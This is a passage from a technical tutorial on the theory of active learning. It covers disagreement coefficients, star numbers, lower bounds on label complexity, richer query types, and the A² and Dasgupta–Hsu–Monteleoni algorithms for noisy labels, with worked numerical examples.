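In *Active Learning for Smooth Problems*, Friedman generalized this idea by proving that active learning gives an exponential improvement if smooth functions describe the hypothesis class, the input space and the distribution. For hypotheses with k adjustable parameters, Friedman showed that the limit of the ratio as r goes to 0 is at most 2k^(3/2). Mahalanabis (2011), in *A note on active learning for smooth problems*, used nearly the same proof with a better geometric inequality and obtained a bound of 2√π·k, or about 3.5k. For 100 parameters, the bound falls from 2,000 to about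 354. For an interval, which has two parameters, Mahalanabis's bound is about 7, and the true limit is 4.

These theorems are about the limit as r goes to 0, so they don't show when the good behaviour starts. The interval of width 0.001 has a limiting ratio of 4 but a coefficient of 1,000. The learner still gets the exponential improvement in that case, but only after it has found the interval.

For linear separators that need not pass through the origin, there are results under much weaker conditions than a uniform sphere. Wiener and colleagues summarise two of them, both from Hanneke's work:

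- If the inputs have any probability density at all, θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε.
- If the density is also bounded, is zero outside a bounded region, and is continuous at some point of that region on the correct boundary, θ(ε) stays below a constant.

The constant in the second result depends on the distribution and on the correct separator, so it may be very large. We can't calculate the number of labels from either result without knowing more about the problem.

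θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε (that is, ε·θ(ε) goes to 0) exactly when the region disputed by B(f, r) shrinks to probability 0 as r does. These are the problems where asking eventually helps. If the region instead always keeps a probability of at least 20%, then θ(ε) is at least 0.2/ε, and CAL keeps asking about at least a fifth of the inputs in the long run. In the extreme case, where the correct rectangle has zero size, everything stays disputed and θ(ε) = 1/ε.

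θ(ε) can also grow at rates between a constant and 1/ε. If θ(ε) is 1/√ε, then at an error rate of 0.01% it is 100, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε. Active learning saves many labels here, but the saving is not exponential. θ grows this way when the boundary can be any curve of a given smoothness, with no fixed number of parameters. The smoother the curves have to be, the more slowly θ grows. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses the term "logarithmic disagreement" for classes where θ(ε) is at most of order log(1/ε) for all the distributions and correct hypotheses under consideration. CAL still needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels for such classes, by the theorem above.

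Some simple rules help extend these results to new problems. Hanneke shows that if two distributions give every set of inputs the same probability to within a factor of 2, their coefficients differ by at most a factor of 4. A result for the uniform distribution therefore also holds, with a worse constant, for distributions that are roughly uniform. When the inputs are a mixture from two sources, or H combines two classes that both contain f, θ is at most the sum of the coefficients for the separate sources or classes.

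Much less is known about neural networks. Zhu gives conditions under which θ is bounded for a set of networks, but these conditions restrict both the data and which networks belong to the set. Zhu notes that researchers have needed extra assumptions to analyse θ even for linear classifiers, and leaves a fuller study of networks to future work.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of questions such as "is feature 3 above 5?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the label. The height of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path from the top to a leaf. Earlier work had shown that θ is finite for trees with uniform inputs, but had not calculated it. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues gave the first explicit bound on θ in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (January 2026).

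They assume that no path asks about the same feature twice and that the n data points fill a regular grid. Distances are measured as fractions of these n points, and θ is the largest coefficient over all trees in the class that could be the correct one. They prove that θ is at most of order (ln n)ᵏ for trees of height at most k. They also prove a lower bound that grows like (ln n)ᵏ⁻¹ when k and the number of features are fixed, so some logarithmic growth is unavoidable for trees of height 2 or more.

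A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, with trees of height 2, shows where the logarithms come from if the correct tree labels every point −. A path can test each feature only once, so it can cut off one side of the grid in each direction but can't isolate a piece in the middle. Any small group of points that a tree labels + must include a corner of the grid or lie along an edge. To label a point + that is i rows and j columns in from the nearest edges, a tree must label at least i·j points +. Trees that label at most r = 1% of the points + can therefore reach only points where i·j is at most 10,000, which between them make up about 17% of the grid. With r = 0.1%, they can reach about 2.4%. The ratio of the reachable share to r rises from 17 to 24 between these two cases and peaks at about 25. The peak is higher on finer grids, but it grows only with the logarithm of n.

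For the general proof, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues split each tree into its leaves. They bound the disputed region for simpler trees that give one label to the inputs in a single leaf and the opposite label to everything else, then add up the results.

The bound fails if paths may test a feature twice. A tree can then require feature 1 to be both at least 500 and at most 500, which picks out a single row of the grid. Each row contains only 0.1% of the points, but together the rows cover the whole grid, so the coefficient jumps from about 25 to at least 1,000, as with narrow intervals. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that when repeated tests are allowed, θ is at least of order n^(1/p) for any dataset of n distinct points with p features. This result applies to the worst correct tree, and a tree whose leaves all contain plenty of data may have a much smaller coefficient. The lower bound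 is also weak when there are many features. With a million points and 10 features, n^(1/p) is only about 4.

The grid matters even more. Suppose all the data lie on a diagonal, so that every feature of the i-th point equals i. A tree can then isolate that point by testing whether feature 1 is at least i and feature 2 is at most i, without testing any feature twice. Each point therefore has its own rival tree, so θ is n, the largest possible value. If the correct tree labels every point −, CAL has to ask about all of them.

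Both assumptions are restrictive in practice. Ordinary tree-fitting programs often use a feature several times on one path, and strong correlations between features, which are common in real data, move the points closer to a diagonal. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues relax the grid assumption slightly by letting some points count up to λ times as much as others, which raises θ by at most a factor of λ². But they don't allow for missing grid points, which correlated features would produce.

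The resulting label guarantee is also useful only for enormous datasets. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combine their bound with an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels, and the guaranteed maximum number of labels includes a factor of (ln n)²ᵏ⁺². For trees of height 3 and a million points, that factor alone is about 1.3 billion, so labelling every point would take far fewer labels than the guaranteed maximum.

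## When can no method get by with few questions?

CAL requests a label for every disputed case it meets. For some problems, no learner can manage with far fewer labels, however carefully it chooses them, even when H contains a perfect hypothesis and every label is correct. The simplest example is the narrow interval from the previous sections, for which CAL kept requesting labels.

### Searching for a single positive point

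Suppose a pool contains n equally likely points on a line, and exactly one of them, picked at random, is +. Some interval contains only that point, so the realizable case holds. A single wrong label gives an error rate of 1/n, so if the permitted error ε is below 1/n, the learner must find the + point.

Each − answer rules out only the point the learner asked about. After q questions, the learner has found the + with probability at most q/n. If it hasn't, it has to guess, which adds at most 1/n to its chance of success. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least (1 − δ)n − 1 questions. For 1,000 points and δ = 5%, that is 949. Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because every fixed list of questions has the same limit.

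With ε just below 1/n, the learner needs about 1/ε labels, which is the passive rate. Binary search fails here because a − label in the middle gives no information about which side the + is on.

The same thing happens when the inputs are uniform on the line. Divide the line into 1/(2ε) stretches, each with probability 2ε, and suppose the correct interval is one of them. Any two of these intervals differ on 4ε of the inputs, so no hypothesis can be within ε of both. Each question tests only one stretch. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, there are 500 stretches and the learner needs at least 474 questions.

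### The star number

This argument uses only the fact that one interval hypothesis labels every point − and, for each point, another hypothesis differs from it at that point alone. The star number s from the previous section is the size of the largest such arrangement in H, meaning the largest number of points x₁, …, xₛ for which H contains hypotheses h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, among these points, each hᵢ differs from h₀ only at xᵢ. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

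In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang work out s for several classes:

- **Thresholds have s = 2.** If the cut-off lies between two points, moving it past either one changes only that point's label. With three points, two must be on the same side of the cut-off, and it can't pass the farther one without also passing the nearer one.
- **Intervals have infinite s**, because a tiny interval can pick out any one point from any number of others.
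- **Intervals of width at least w, within the line from 0 to 1, have s of about 2/w.** Space the points slightly more than w/2 apart, and centre an interval of width w on each. Each interval then contains only its own point. For w = 0.1, s is between 20 and 22.

The star number s is never smaller than the VC dimension d, because if H can label a set of points in every possible way, it can label them all − and can also change any one of them to +. But s can be far larger than d, as with intervals, where d is 2.

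Linear separators in the plane also have an infinite star number, because the interval problem can be placed inside them. Move each point t on the line to the point (t, t²) on a parabola, and consider the separator that labels (x, y) as + when

y ≤ 2ax − a² + c.

On the parabola, y = t², so this condition becomes (t − a)² ≤ c. The separator labels the curve + from a − √c to a + √c, just as an interval centred on a would. If c is small enough, only one point of the pool is +. A learner that can ask only about points on the curve faces the same search as before, even though the points now have two coordinates. The same construction works on any curve that bends in one direction throughout, such as a circle.

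The previous section gave much better results for linear separators when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. Those results are consistent with this one because the distribution here is different and puts all the probability on a curve.

### What the worst case costs

The worst-case label complexity is the number of labels that the best method needs to meet the standard for every distribution P and every correct hypothesis in H. Hanneke and Yang proved that for an infinite class with ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, it is at least of order

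max{min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε)}

and at most of order

min{s, d/ε, s·d/log s} · log(1/ε).

If s is finite, the number of labels therefore grows like log(1/ε). If s is infinite and d is finite, it grows at least like 1/ε, and active learning can improve on passive learning by at most constant and logarithmic factors. (A finite class always has a finite s, and a fixed number of questions is enough to identify the correct hypothesis.)

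The lower bound involving s comes from the search for a single + point. If each point of a star has probability slightly above ε, and one of them also gets whatever probability is left, the learner must label every point correctly, so it has to ask about nearly all of them. A large finite s therefore delays the saving in labels. If every interval has width at least 0.001, s is about 2,000, and in the worst case no method saves many labels until ε is well below 1/2,000.

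The star number s is also the largest possible value of the disagreement coefficient θ. We saw in the previous section that θ reaches s when the points of a star are equally likely.

To show that θ can't be larger than s, we take the hypotheses within distance r of h* and draw a large sample. At every disputed sample point, at least one of these hypotheses differs from h*. We keep as few hypotheses as possible while preserving this property. Each kept hypothesis must have a point where it alone among them differs from h*, since otherwise we could drop it. These points form a star around h*, so we keep at most s hypotheses. Each differs from h* on a share of at most about r of the sample, so the disputed share is at most about s·r, and its ratio to r is at most s.

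When s is finite, θ is therefore bounded for every distribution, and CAL's label complexity grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). So in the worst case, a better method can improve on CAL's constants and logarithmic factors, but it can't reduce the number of labels needed from 1/ε to log(1/ε).

Giving every label its own box can remove the barrier. Two-label rectangles have an infinite star number because a tiny rectangle could lie anywhere among the − points. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies pools in which each of k labels has its own box, and no box contains a point with a different label. Once the learner knows some points with a label, it can infer that label for everything in the smallest box around them. A new point is disputed only if it extends the box for its label. Among the first i points, at most 2p per label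 would do so if they came last, where p is the number of coordinates. If the points arrive in random order, the i-th point is therefore disputed with probability at most 2kp/i. With two labels in the plane, CAL asks about at most 46 of 1,000 points on average. Black and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

### Keeping the correct hypothesis fixed

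In the interval lower bound, the correct interval gets narrower as ε falls. In a real problem the interval is fixed, and as we saw in the previous section, the learner needs few more labels once it has found the first +. The number of labels needed for any fixed interval therefore grows like log(1/ε).

Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) proved in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that asymptotically fewer than 1/ε labels are always enough in this sense. In Hanneke's later restatement, for any class of finite VC dimension, any fixed distribution and any passive method, some active method needs asymptotically fewer labels for every nontrivial correct hypothesis. The original method had to be tailored to the distribution, and the result did not establish how large the saving is or whether an efficient algorithm can achieve it.

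Balcan and colleagues get this improvement by changing the measure of success to the number of labels a learner needs to be accurate, even if it can't verify its accuracy. Suppose a learner has asked about 500 random points and every answer was −. If it returns "everything is −" and the correct interval has width 0.1%, its error rate is 0.1%. But an interval twice as wide would produce the same 500 answers 37% of the time. So the learner can be accurate long before it can guarantee its accuracy, and a user who wants that guarantee still needs the extra labels.

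In *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues studied how fast the error can fall when P and the correct hypothesis are fixed. They proved that every class has exactly one of four rates: arbitrarily fast, e⁻ⁿ, slightly faster than 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. A rate of e⁻ⁿ means that the error after n labels is at most C·e^(−cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the problem. The table compares the four rates with worst-case rates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

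| Class | Active, worst case | Active, fixed problem | Passive, fixed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the integers | e⁻ⁿ | Arbitrarily fast | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds on the line | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Intervals on the line | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Linear separators in the plane | 1/n | Faster than 1/n, sometimes barely | 1/n |
| All possible classifiers | No guarantee | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

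Intervals improve greatly because the learner faces only one hard search. After it finds a +, it has two threshold problems left, with a star number of 4. With linear separators, the learner can face one hard search after another because, whatever the answers, the surviving separators can still single out each point in some new, larger set. Hanneke and colleagues call this structure of ever-larger stars a star tree and prove that a class can reach e⁻ⁿ only if it has no infinite star tree.

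### Asking richer questions

Invented inputs can make the parabola problem easy. Under the separator above, an invented point (x, y) is + exactly when

(a − x)² ≤ x² − y + c.

When c is tiny, asking about the point (0.25, 0) therefore shows whether a lies between 0 and 0.5. A different point below the curve tests a different range, so the learner can use binary search to find the one + among 1,000 points in about 10 questions. A pool that lies on the curve contains none of these points below it. Intervals on a line remain hard even when the learner can invent inputs, because every invented input is also a point on the line.

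Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give a simple proof that a learner that can ask about invented inputs can learn linear separators in the plane with order log(1/ε) labels under every distribution. Their method divides the pool into four parts around a central point, each containing a fixed share of the pool. The learner then asks about a constant number of invented inputs, which determines the labels of a fixed share of the remaining points, and repeats the process.

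Nobody has yet found a counterpart of the star number that shows which classes become easy to learn when the learner can ask about invented inputs. One candidate is the number of such questions needed to verify the labels of a whole pool when those labels are already known. Wang and Dughmi rule this out with a class in which two questions are always enough to verify the labels, but a learner that doesn't know them needs a number of questions that grows like a power of 1/ε.

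Wang and Dughmi propose a different measure, the synthesized halving dimension. It is the number of invented questions, chosen together in advance, that always suffice to halve the possible labellings of a pool, whatever the learner already knows. If this number stays constant as the pool grows, the learner can label any m points with order log m questions. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that the converse holds for infinite classes, meaning that order log m questions are enough only if the number stays constant.

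They prove this when the learner needs at most log m + B questions for some constant B, in which case 2^(B+2) − 1 questions are always enough to halve the possibilities. They also construct a sequence of finite classes for which the conjecture's conclusion fails. In these classes, the correct hypothesis belongs to one of n groups. The learner has to ask about at least n/2 groups to be sure of halving the possibilities, although 2n questions identify the hypothesis. Whether a single infinite class can behave this way remains open.

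A teacher can also help by finding an example instead of labelling one. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, describe a hate speech filter. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but a person can find some with a quick web search. For intervals, one positive example reduces the number of labels needed from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

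LARCH alternates such searches with a version of CAL. It starts with a very simple class, such as the single rule that labels everything −, and asks the teacher for an example that every surviving hypothesis gets wrong. If the teacher finds one, LARCH moves to the simplest class that fits all the data. When the correct rule is a union of k intervals, each counterexample either reveals a new interval or shows that a known one has a gap. The disagreement coefficient stays at or below 4k, and LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches. For three intervals and ε = 0.1%, that is at most 12 searches, plus ordinary label requests.

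The guarantee also depends on the teacher being right when they report that no counterexample exists. Finding an example of hate speech that the filter missed is easier than establishing that it missed none.

Region queries let the learner ask whether all the pool points in some region have a given label. To find a single + on a line, it can ask whether the left half is all −, and continue by binary search. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) also gives a method for linear separators in the plane. Two lines can divide any pool into four regions with about a quarter of the points in each. The correct boundary is a straight line, so it crosses each of the two lines at most once and misses at least one region. The learner can find such a region and label its points with at most eight questions, one for each of the two labels in each region. Repeating this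 on the remaining points labels a pool of a million in about 50 rounds, with at most about 400 questions.

More generally, Kontonis and colleagues prove that on the order of d·log n region queries can label any n points, using a family of regions with VC dimension at most 6d. With much simpler regions, the number of queries needed for some classes grows as a power of n. Their general method isn't computationally efficient, but they give efficient methods for boxes, unions of intervals and linear separators.

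The number of questions can understate the teacher's work in this setting. The teacher may be able to check quickly that a region contains only − points if the region has a simple meaning, but otherwise may have to inspect every point in it, which is the work active learning is meant to avoid.

### When sampled points can replace invented ones

A learner can ask about a point in the pool instead of one it invents if the two are close enough. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (November 2026), Dravyansh Sharma works out when this is possible for linear separators through the origin.

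For these separators, only an input's direction from the origin affects its label, and the opposite direction has the opposite label. The learner runs an algorithm designed for invented inputs. Each time the algorithm requests a point, the learner waits for a sampled point in nearly the same direction, or in nearly the opposite direction, in which case it reverses the answer. Even a close match can give the wrong answer if the requested point is near the boundary, so the learner first uses unlabelled data to estimate how close the match has to be, and the algorithm tolerates wrong answers very near the boundary.

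This works if no flat surface through the origin has positive probability and every range of directions, however narrow, has positive probability either itself or in its mirror image. The learner then needs only order p·log³p·log(p/(εδ)) labels in p dimensions, and this bound is the same for every such distribution. Sharma shows that both conditions are necessary for a general result. If either is dropped, there are distributions for which a pool learner needs order 1/ε labels even with unlimited unlabelled data, while a learner that can invent inputs needs only order log(1/ε).

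The saving in labels can require an enormous amount of unlabelled data. Suppose the learner decides in advance to inspect a million unlabelled points. A distribution can put nearly all its probability on small clusters, arranged so that a separator can cut off any one of them, and spread the remaining hundred-millionth over all directions. This distribution satisfies both conditions, but with 99% probability the million points all come from the clusters. The learner then faces the search for a single point again and needs at least 1/(10ε) labels. In three or more dimensions, such a distribution exists for any number of unlabelled points fixed in advance.

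Methods can also need too much unlabelled data under ordinary distributions. When the directions are uniform, a method that waits for matching points needs exponentially many draws in p, although other methods designed for that distribution need only about p/ε unlabelled points.

### How heavy the tails can be

CAL doesn't need such a simulation if the distribution is regular enough. Sharma found exactly how much regularity it needs within a broad family called s-concave distributions. We write the exponent as κ because s already stands for the star number. For negative κ, a density f belongs to the family if f^κ is convex wherever f is positive. For κ = 0, log f must be concave, as it is for a Gaussian. More negative values allow heavier tails. For example, a density proportional to (1 + distance)^(−k) has κ = −1/k.

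The results concern separators through the mean in three or more dimensions, with the data rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. The table shows how the number of labels grows when the unlabelled budget must be fixed in advance for the whole family. The last two rows omit logarithmic factors. A distribution is symmetric here if x and −x have the same density.

| Exponent κ | Symmetric distributions | All distributions in the family |
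|---|---|---|
| Above −1/(p + 1) | Powers of log(1/ε) | Powers of log(1/ε) |
| Above −1/p, up to −1/(p + 1) | Powers of log(1/ε) | ε^(−(p−2)/p) |
| −1/p or below | 1/ε | 1/ε |

CAL achieves these rates, and no method with a fixed unlabelled budget can do better in the last two rows, apart from logarithmic factors. In the intermediate range, the number of labels for the general family grows like ε^(−1/3) in three dimensions. In 10 dimensions it grows like ε^(−0.8), which is close to the passive rate.

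Without symmetry, a very rare, distant tail can pull the mean towards the edge of the main body of data. Separators through the mean can then cut off many small, separate caps at that edge, which recreates the interval problem. A symmetric distribution keeps its mean in the middle, but when κ ≤ −1/p, even symmetric distributions can contain a large star in their directions.

With an unlimited pool and a fixed dimension and δ, the simulation of invented inputs needs only order log(1/ε) labels at every finite κ. Balcan and Zhang's earlier guarantees hold down to κ = −1/(2p + 3), which is −1/9 in three dimensions, compared with the new threshold of −1/4 for all distributions in the family. But Balcan and Zhang's algorithms run in polynomial time and tolerate some wrong labels, while Sharma's guarantees for these distributions assume every answer is correct.

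## What changes when the answers can be wrong?

In the agnostic case, the learner can't drop a hypothesis for one wrong prediction, because even the best hypothesis h* has an error rate of ν. It needs evidence that some other hypothesis is better. Suppose one threshold gets 3 of 20 random labels wrong and another gets 5 wrong. At 95% confidence, either true error rate could be up to 33 percentage points away from the observed one, so the threshold with 5 mistakes may well be better. With 300 and 500 mistakes on 2,000 labels, the margin is 3.3 points. The true error rates then lie between 11.7% and 18.3% for the first threshold and between 21.7% and 28.3% for the second, so the learner can safely discard the second.

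These margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its expected value. For N hypotheses and n random labels, every observed error rate is within

w = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. To halve the margin, the learner needs four times as many labels.

The agnostic version space V therefore contains every hypothesis that is not yet significantly worse than the best, including hypotheses that contradict some of the answers. DIS(V) is still the set of inputs on which members of V differ, and the learner still asks only about those. But V shrinks more slowly, because removing a hypothesis takes many answers.

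### The A² algorithm

Balcan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called A², for "agnostic active". It was the first active learning algorithm with a guarantee under every kind of noise, and it assumes only that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. V starts as the whole class H. Each round then fixes the current region of disagreement, R = DIS(V), and goes as follows:

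1. Draw inputs from P, skip those outside R, and ask for the labels of those inside.
2. For each hypothesis h in V, use these labels to compute a lower bound LB(h) and an upper bound UB(h) on its error rate inside R. With the margin above, these are the observed error rate minus w and plus w.
3. Remove every hypothesis whose lower bound is higher than the smallest upper bound in V.
4. If the survivors dispute less than half of R, start a new round with their region of disagreement and a fresh sample. Otherwise, enlarge the sample and go back to step 2.

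Each time the learner enlarges its sample, it requests twice as many new labels as it already has in the round, plus one, so the sample sizes are 1, 4, 13, 40, 121, 364, 1,093 and so on. The algorithm stops when the probability of R times the difference between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound is at most ε. It then returns the hypothesis with the smallest upper bound.

As long as all the bounds are correct, A² never removes h*. The lower bound for h* is at most its true error rate in R. That rate is at most the true error rate of any rival, which is at most the rival's upper bound. The algorithm divides δ among the bounds as in the analysis of CAL, so the k-th set of bounds fails with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)).

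### Why errors inside the region are enough

This argument assumes that h* has the lowest error rate inside R as well as overall. This assumption needs a proof, because the inputs in R are not a fair sample from P.

We can split the error rate of any hypothesis into two parts:

er(h) = P(R) · (error rate inside R) + (1 − P(R)) · (error rate outside R).

Outside R, all hypotheses in V give the same labels, so they make the same mistakes there. The second part is therefore equal for all of them, and for any two hypotheses h and h′ in V,

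er(h) − er(h′) = P(R) · (difference between their error rates inside R).

So the surviving hypothesis with the lowest error rate inside R also has the lowest error rate overall among the survivors, and the learner never needs to know how many mistakes they share outside R.

Hanneke points out that this equation also explains the saving. If R contains 5% of the inputs, an overall difference of 1 percentage point becomes 20 points inside R. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with its inverse square, so detecting this one inside R takes about 1/400 as many labels as in a sample from all of P.

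A² can sometimes find a hypothesis whose error rate is within ε of the best in H using fewer labels than it would need to measure that error rate to within ε. We can then know that the hypothesis is nearly the best in H without knowing how often it is wrong.

### A round with noisy thresholds

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and H contains the 1,001 thresholds with cut-offs 0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1. The best cut-off is 0.4, and the teacher gives the wrong label at random 5% of the time. A threshold with cut-off z then has an error rate of 5% + 0.9·|z − 0.4|, because moving the cut-off from 0.4 past an input raises the chance of a mistake on that input from 5% to 95%.

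In the first round, R is the whole line. The table shows what A² would keep with δ = 5% if the observed error rates equaled the true ones.

| Labels so far | Margin w (percentage points) | Surviving cut-offs | Inputs still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41.2 | All | 100% |
| 121 | 24.1 | 0 to 0.93 | 93% |
| 364 | 14.0 | 0.09 to 0.71 | 62% |
| 1,093 | 8.2 | 0.22 to 0.58 | 36% |

With 1,093 labels, the cut-off 0.4 has an observed error rate of 5% and an upper bound of 13.2%. The cut-off 0.6 has an observed rate of 23% and a lower bound of 14.8%, so the learner removes it. The cut-off 0.55 has an observed rate of 18.5% and a lower bound of 10.3%, so it stays. The disputed share is now below one half, and the round ends.

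In the second round, the learner asks only about inputs between 0.22 and 0.58. In the first round, the cut-offs 0.5 and 0.4 had error rates of 14% and 5%, which made them hard to distinguish. Inside the new region, the error rate of 0.5 rises to about 30% while that of 0.4 stays at 5%, so another 1,093 labels are enough to remove 0.5. The disputed share falls to about 14% after this round and 5% after the next. In the fourth round, after another 1,093 labels, the learner meets the stopping rule for ε = 1%.

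The total is 4,372 labels. A passive learner using the same margin on a single random sample would need about 212,000 labels to bring the corresponding difference between bounds down to 1 percentage point. Sharper margins would reduce both numbers, especially the passive one, because this kind of noise is mild.

### When the noise is near the boundary

If the noise is spread evenly, every round is equally easy, because the best threshold, h*, has an error rate of 5% in any region. But noise is often worst near the boundary, and R shrinks toward the boundary. If all the mistakes of h* are in R, its error rate there is ν/P(R), which rises as R shrinks. When ν is 1%, the error rate inside R can reach 8% by the time R contains an eighth of the inputs.

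Balcan and colleagues prove that A² still makes progress with thresholds, whatever the pattern of the noise, as long as R is large enough compared with ν. They consider the thresholds that disagree with h* on at least a quarter of R. Removing all of them leaves at most a quarter of R in dispute on each side of h*, and so halves the region. Inside R,

- h* has an error rate of at most ν/P(R), and
- each of these distant thresholds has an error rate of at least 1/4 − ν/P(R).

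If the gap between each hypothesis's lower and upper bounds is less than 1/8 − ν/P(R), then the upper bound for h* is below 1/8 and the lower bounds for the distant thresholds are above 1/8. A² therefore removes all the distant thresholds.

With ν at 1%, the permitted gap in the first round is 11.5 percentage points, which takes about 2,200 labels with the class and margin from the example above. When R has shrunk to an eighth of the inputs, the permitted gap is 4.5 points, which takes more than 14,000 labels. When R reaches 8% of the inputs, the permitted gap is zero, and the argument no longer guarantees that R will halve.

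The number of labels needed depends on how ν compares with ε. If ν is below ε/16, the learner reaches its target before the noise becomes a problem, and the number of labels grows only slightly faster than log(1/ε). If ν is larger than ε, the region can stop shrinking at a size of order ν. The learner then has to compare error rates inside R to within about ε/ν, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. For ν = 1% and ε = 0.1%, that factor is 100.

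### Two fits and a gap

A² discards its labels at the start of each round, and in its original form it has to keep an explicit list of candidate hypotheses. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided both problems in 2007 with an algorithm that handles inputs one at a time, as CAL does. It puts the inputs it has seen in two sets. The inferred set contains inputs that the learner labelled itself, and the requested set contains inputs that the teacher labelled. For each new input x, it does the following:

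1. Consider only the hypotheses that agree with every label in the inferred set. Among those that give x the label +, find the one with the fewest errors on the requested set, and call it h₊. Find h₋ in the same way among those that give x the label −.
2. If only one of the two exists, infer the label that it gives x.
3. If both exist, compare their error rates on all the inputs seen so far. If the gap is larger than a threshold g, infer the label given by the hypothesis with the lower error rate.
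4. If the gap is g or less, ask the teacher.

The learner then adds the input to the inferred set if it inferred the label, or to the requested set if it asked for the label. At the end, the learner considers only the hypotheses that agree with every inferred label and returns the one with the fewest errors on the requested set.

CAL infers a label only when the opposite label is impossible to fit, while this algorithm also infers one when the opposite label fits much worse. Like CAL, it uses two fits, so it doesn't have to list V. Dasgupta and colleagues show that A² can run on the same kind of fits.

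The threshold g has to allow for chance. Let e₊ and e₋ be the observed error rates of h₊ and h₋ after n inputs, and let K be the largest number of ways that H can label 2n inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues use

g = β² + β(√e₊ + √e₋), where β² = (4/n) · ln(8n(n + 1)K²/δ).

For thresholds, K is 2n + 1. Suppose that after 2,000 inputs, h₋ has made 130 mistakes and h₊ has made 800, and δ is 5%. Their error rates are 6.5% and 40%, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. The formula gives g = 31.5 points, which is smaller than the gap, so the learner infers that x is −. If h₊ had made only 620 mistakes, the gap would be 24.5 points and g would be 29.4, so the learner would request the label of x.

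The fits are also harder to compute than CAL's, because finding the line with the fewest mistakes can take impractically long in high dimensions. The fits are easy to compute for intervals and for rectangles in the plane.

### Why wrong inferred labels do no harm

An inferred label is the one the learner concludes h* would give, which may differ from the teacher's answer. If the teacher mislabels 5% of inputs at random, about 5% of the inferred labels will differ from the answers the teacher would have given. Hanneke describes an inferred label as a "denoised" version of the true one. The learner's goal is to match h*, so the label h* gives is the right one to use.

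A statistical problem remains because the margin for error applies to random examples labelled by the teacher, while the learner computes its error rates partly on labels it assigned itself. Hsu explains that the solution is to look only at differences between error rates.

Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 inputs, and it inferred the labels of 900 and requested the other 100. If it had asked about the 900 as well, the teacher would have contradicted 45 of the inferred labels. Say h₊ has 60 recorded mistakes and h₋ has 20, all on the requested set. Both agree with all 900 inferred labels, so under the teacher's labels each would have 45 more mistakes, or 105 and 65. The gap is 40 mistakes either way. The learner can therefore calculate the gap it would have seen on a fully labelled random sample, even though it can't calculate either error rate on that sample.

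This also shows why, with probability at least 1 − δ, every inferred label matches h*. Suppose all the labels inferred so far match h*, and the learner now infers − for x although h* labels x as +. Then h* was one of the candidates for h₊, so it has at least as many recorded mistakes as h₊. The observed error rate of h* is therefore higher than that of h₋ by more than chance can explain. So h₋ would have a lower true error rate than h*, which is impossible because h* has the lowest true error rate in H.

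Only the labels the teacher gave may conflict with h*. The learner therefore requires its hypotheses to agree with the labels it inferred, but merely tries to minimise their errors on the teacher's labels.

### How large the gap needs to be

The formula for g is more complicated than the Hoeffding margin because g has to be small when the error rates are small. Hoeffding's margin shrinks like 1/√n even if the labels contain no noise, while g can shrink roughly like 1/n. If the probability of asking for the n-th input's label were 1/√n, the learner would ask for about 2,000 labels in a stream of a million inputs, compared with about 14 if the probability were 1/n. Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise that a small difference in the margin becomes an exponential difference in the number of labels.

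However, the constants in the formula for g are large. For thresholds with a cut-off of 0.5, uniform inputs, δ = 5% and a teacher who happens to make no mistakes, the formula makes the learner ask about nearly all of the first 680 inputs and about 2,800 of the first 10,000. CAL would request about 18 labels for the same 10,000 inputs. The number of questions grows slowly only on longer streams, reaching about 7,900 for a million inputs. Much of the difference from CAL comes from not assuming that the labels are correct, and the rest comes from using bounds that have to work for any distribution. Hsu warns that in practice the constants may cancel out the benefits of active learning.

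Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on streams of 10,000 inputs, repeating each experiment 20 times. For thresholds with evenly spread noise, the number of label requests was exponentially smaller than the number of inputs. When the noise was concentrated near the boundary, the reduction was only polynomial, as the analysis of A² suggests. In one run with intervals, where the correct interval covered a fifth of the line and 10% of labels were wrong, the learner requested 2,141 labels. After the initial phase, it asked mostly about inputs near the two ends of the interval. In a run with rectangles and 1% noise, it requested 509 labels for 1,000 inputs.

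### The label bound for A²

Hanneke analysed A² in 2007 using the disagreement coefficient θ. In Hsu's restatement, A² needs a number of labels of order

θ² · (ν²/ε² + 1) · (d·log²(1/ε) + log(1/δ)·log(1/ε)),

apart from a log log(1/ε) term. This has the same overall structure as the bound for CAL, but two things are worse.

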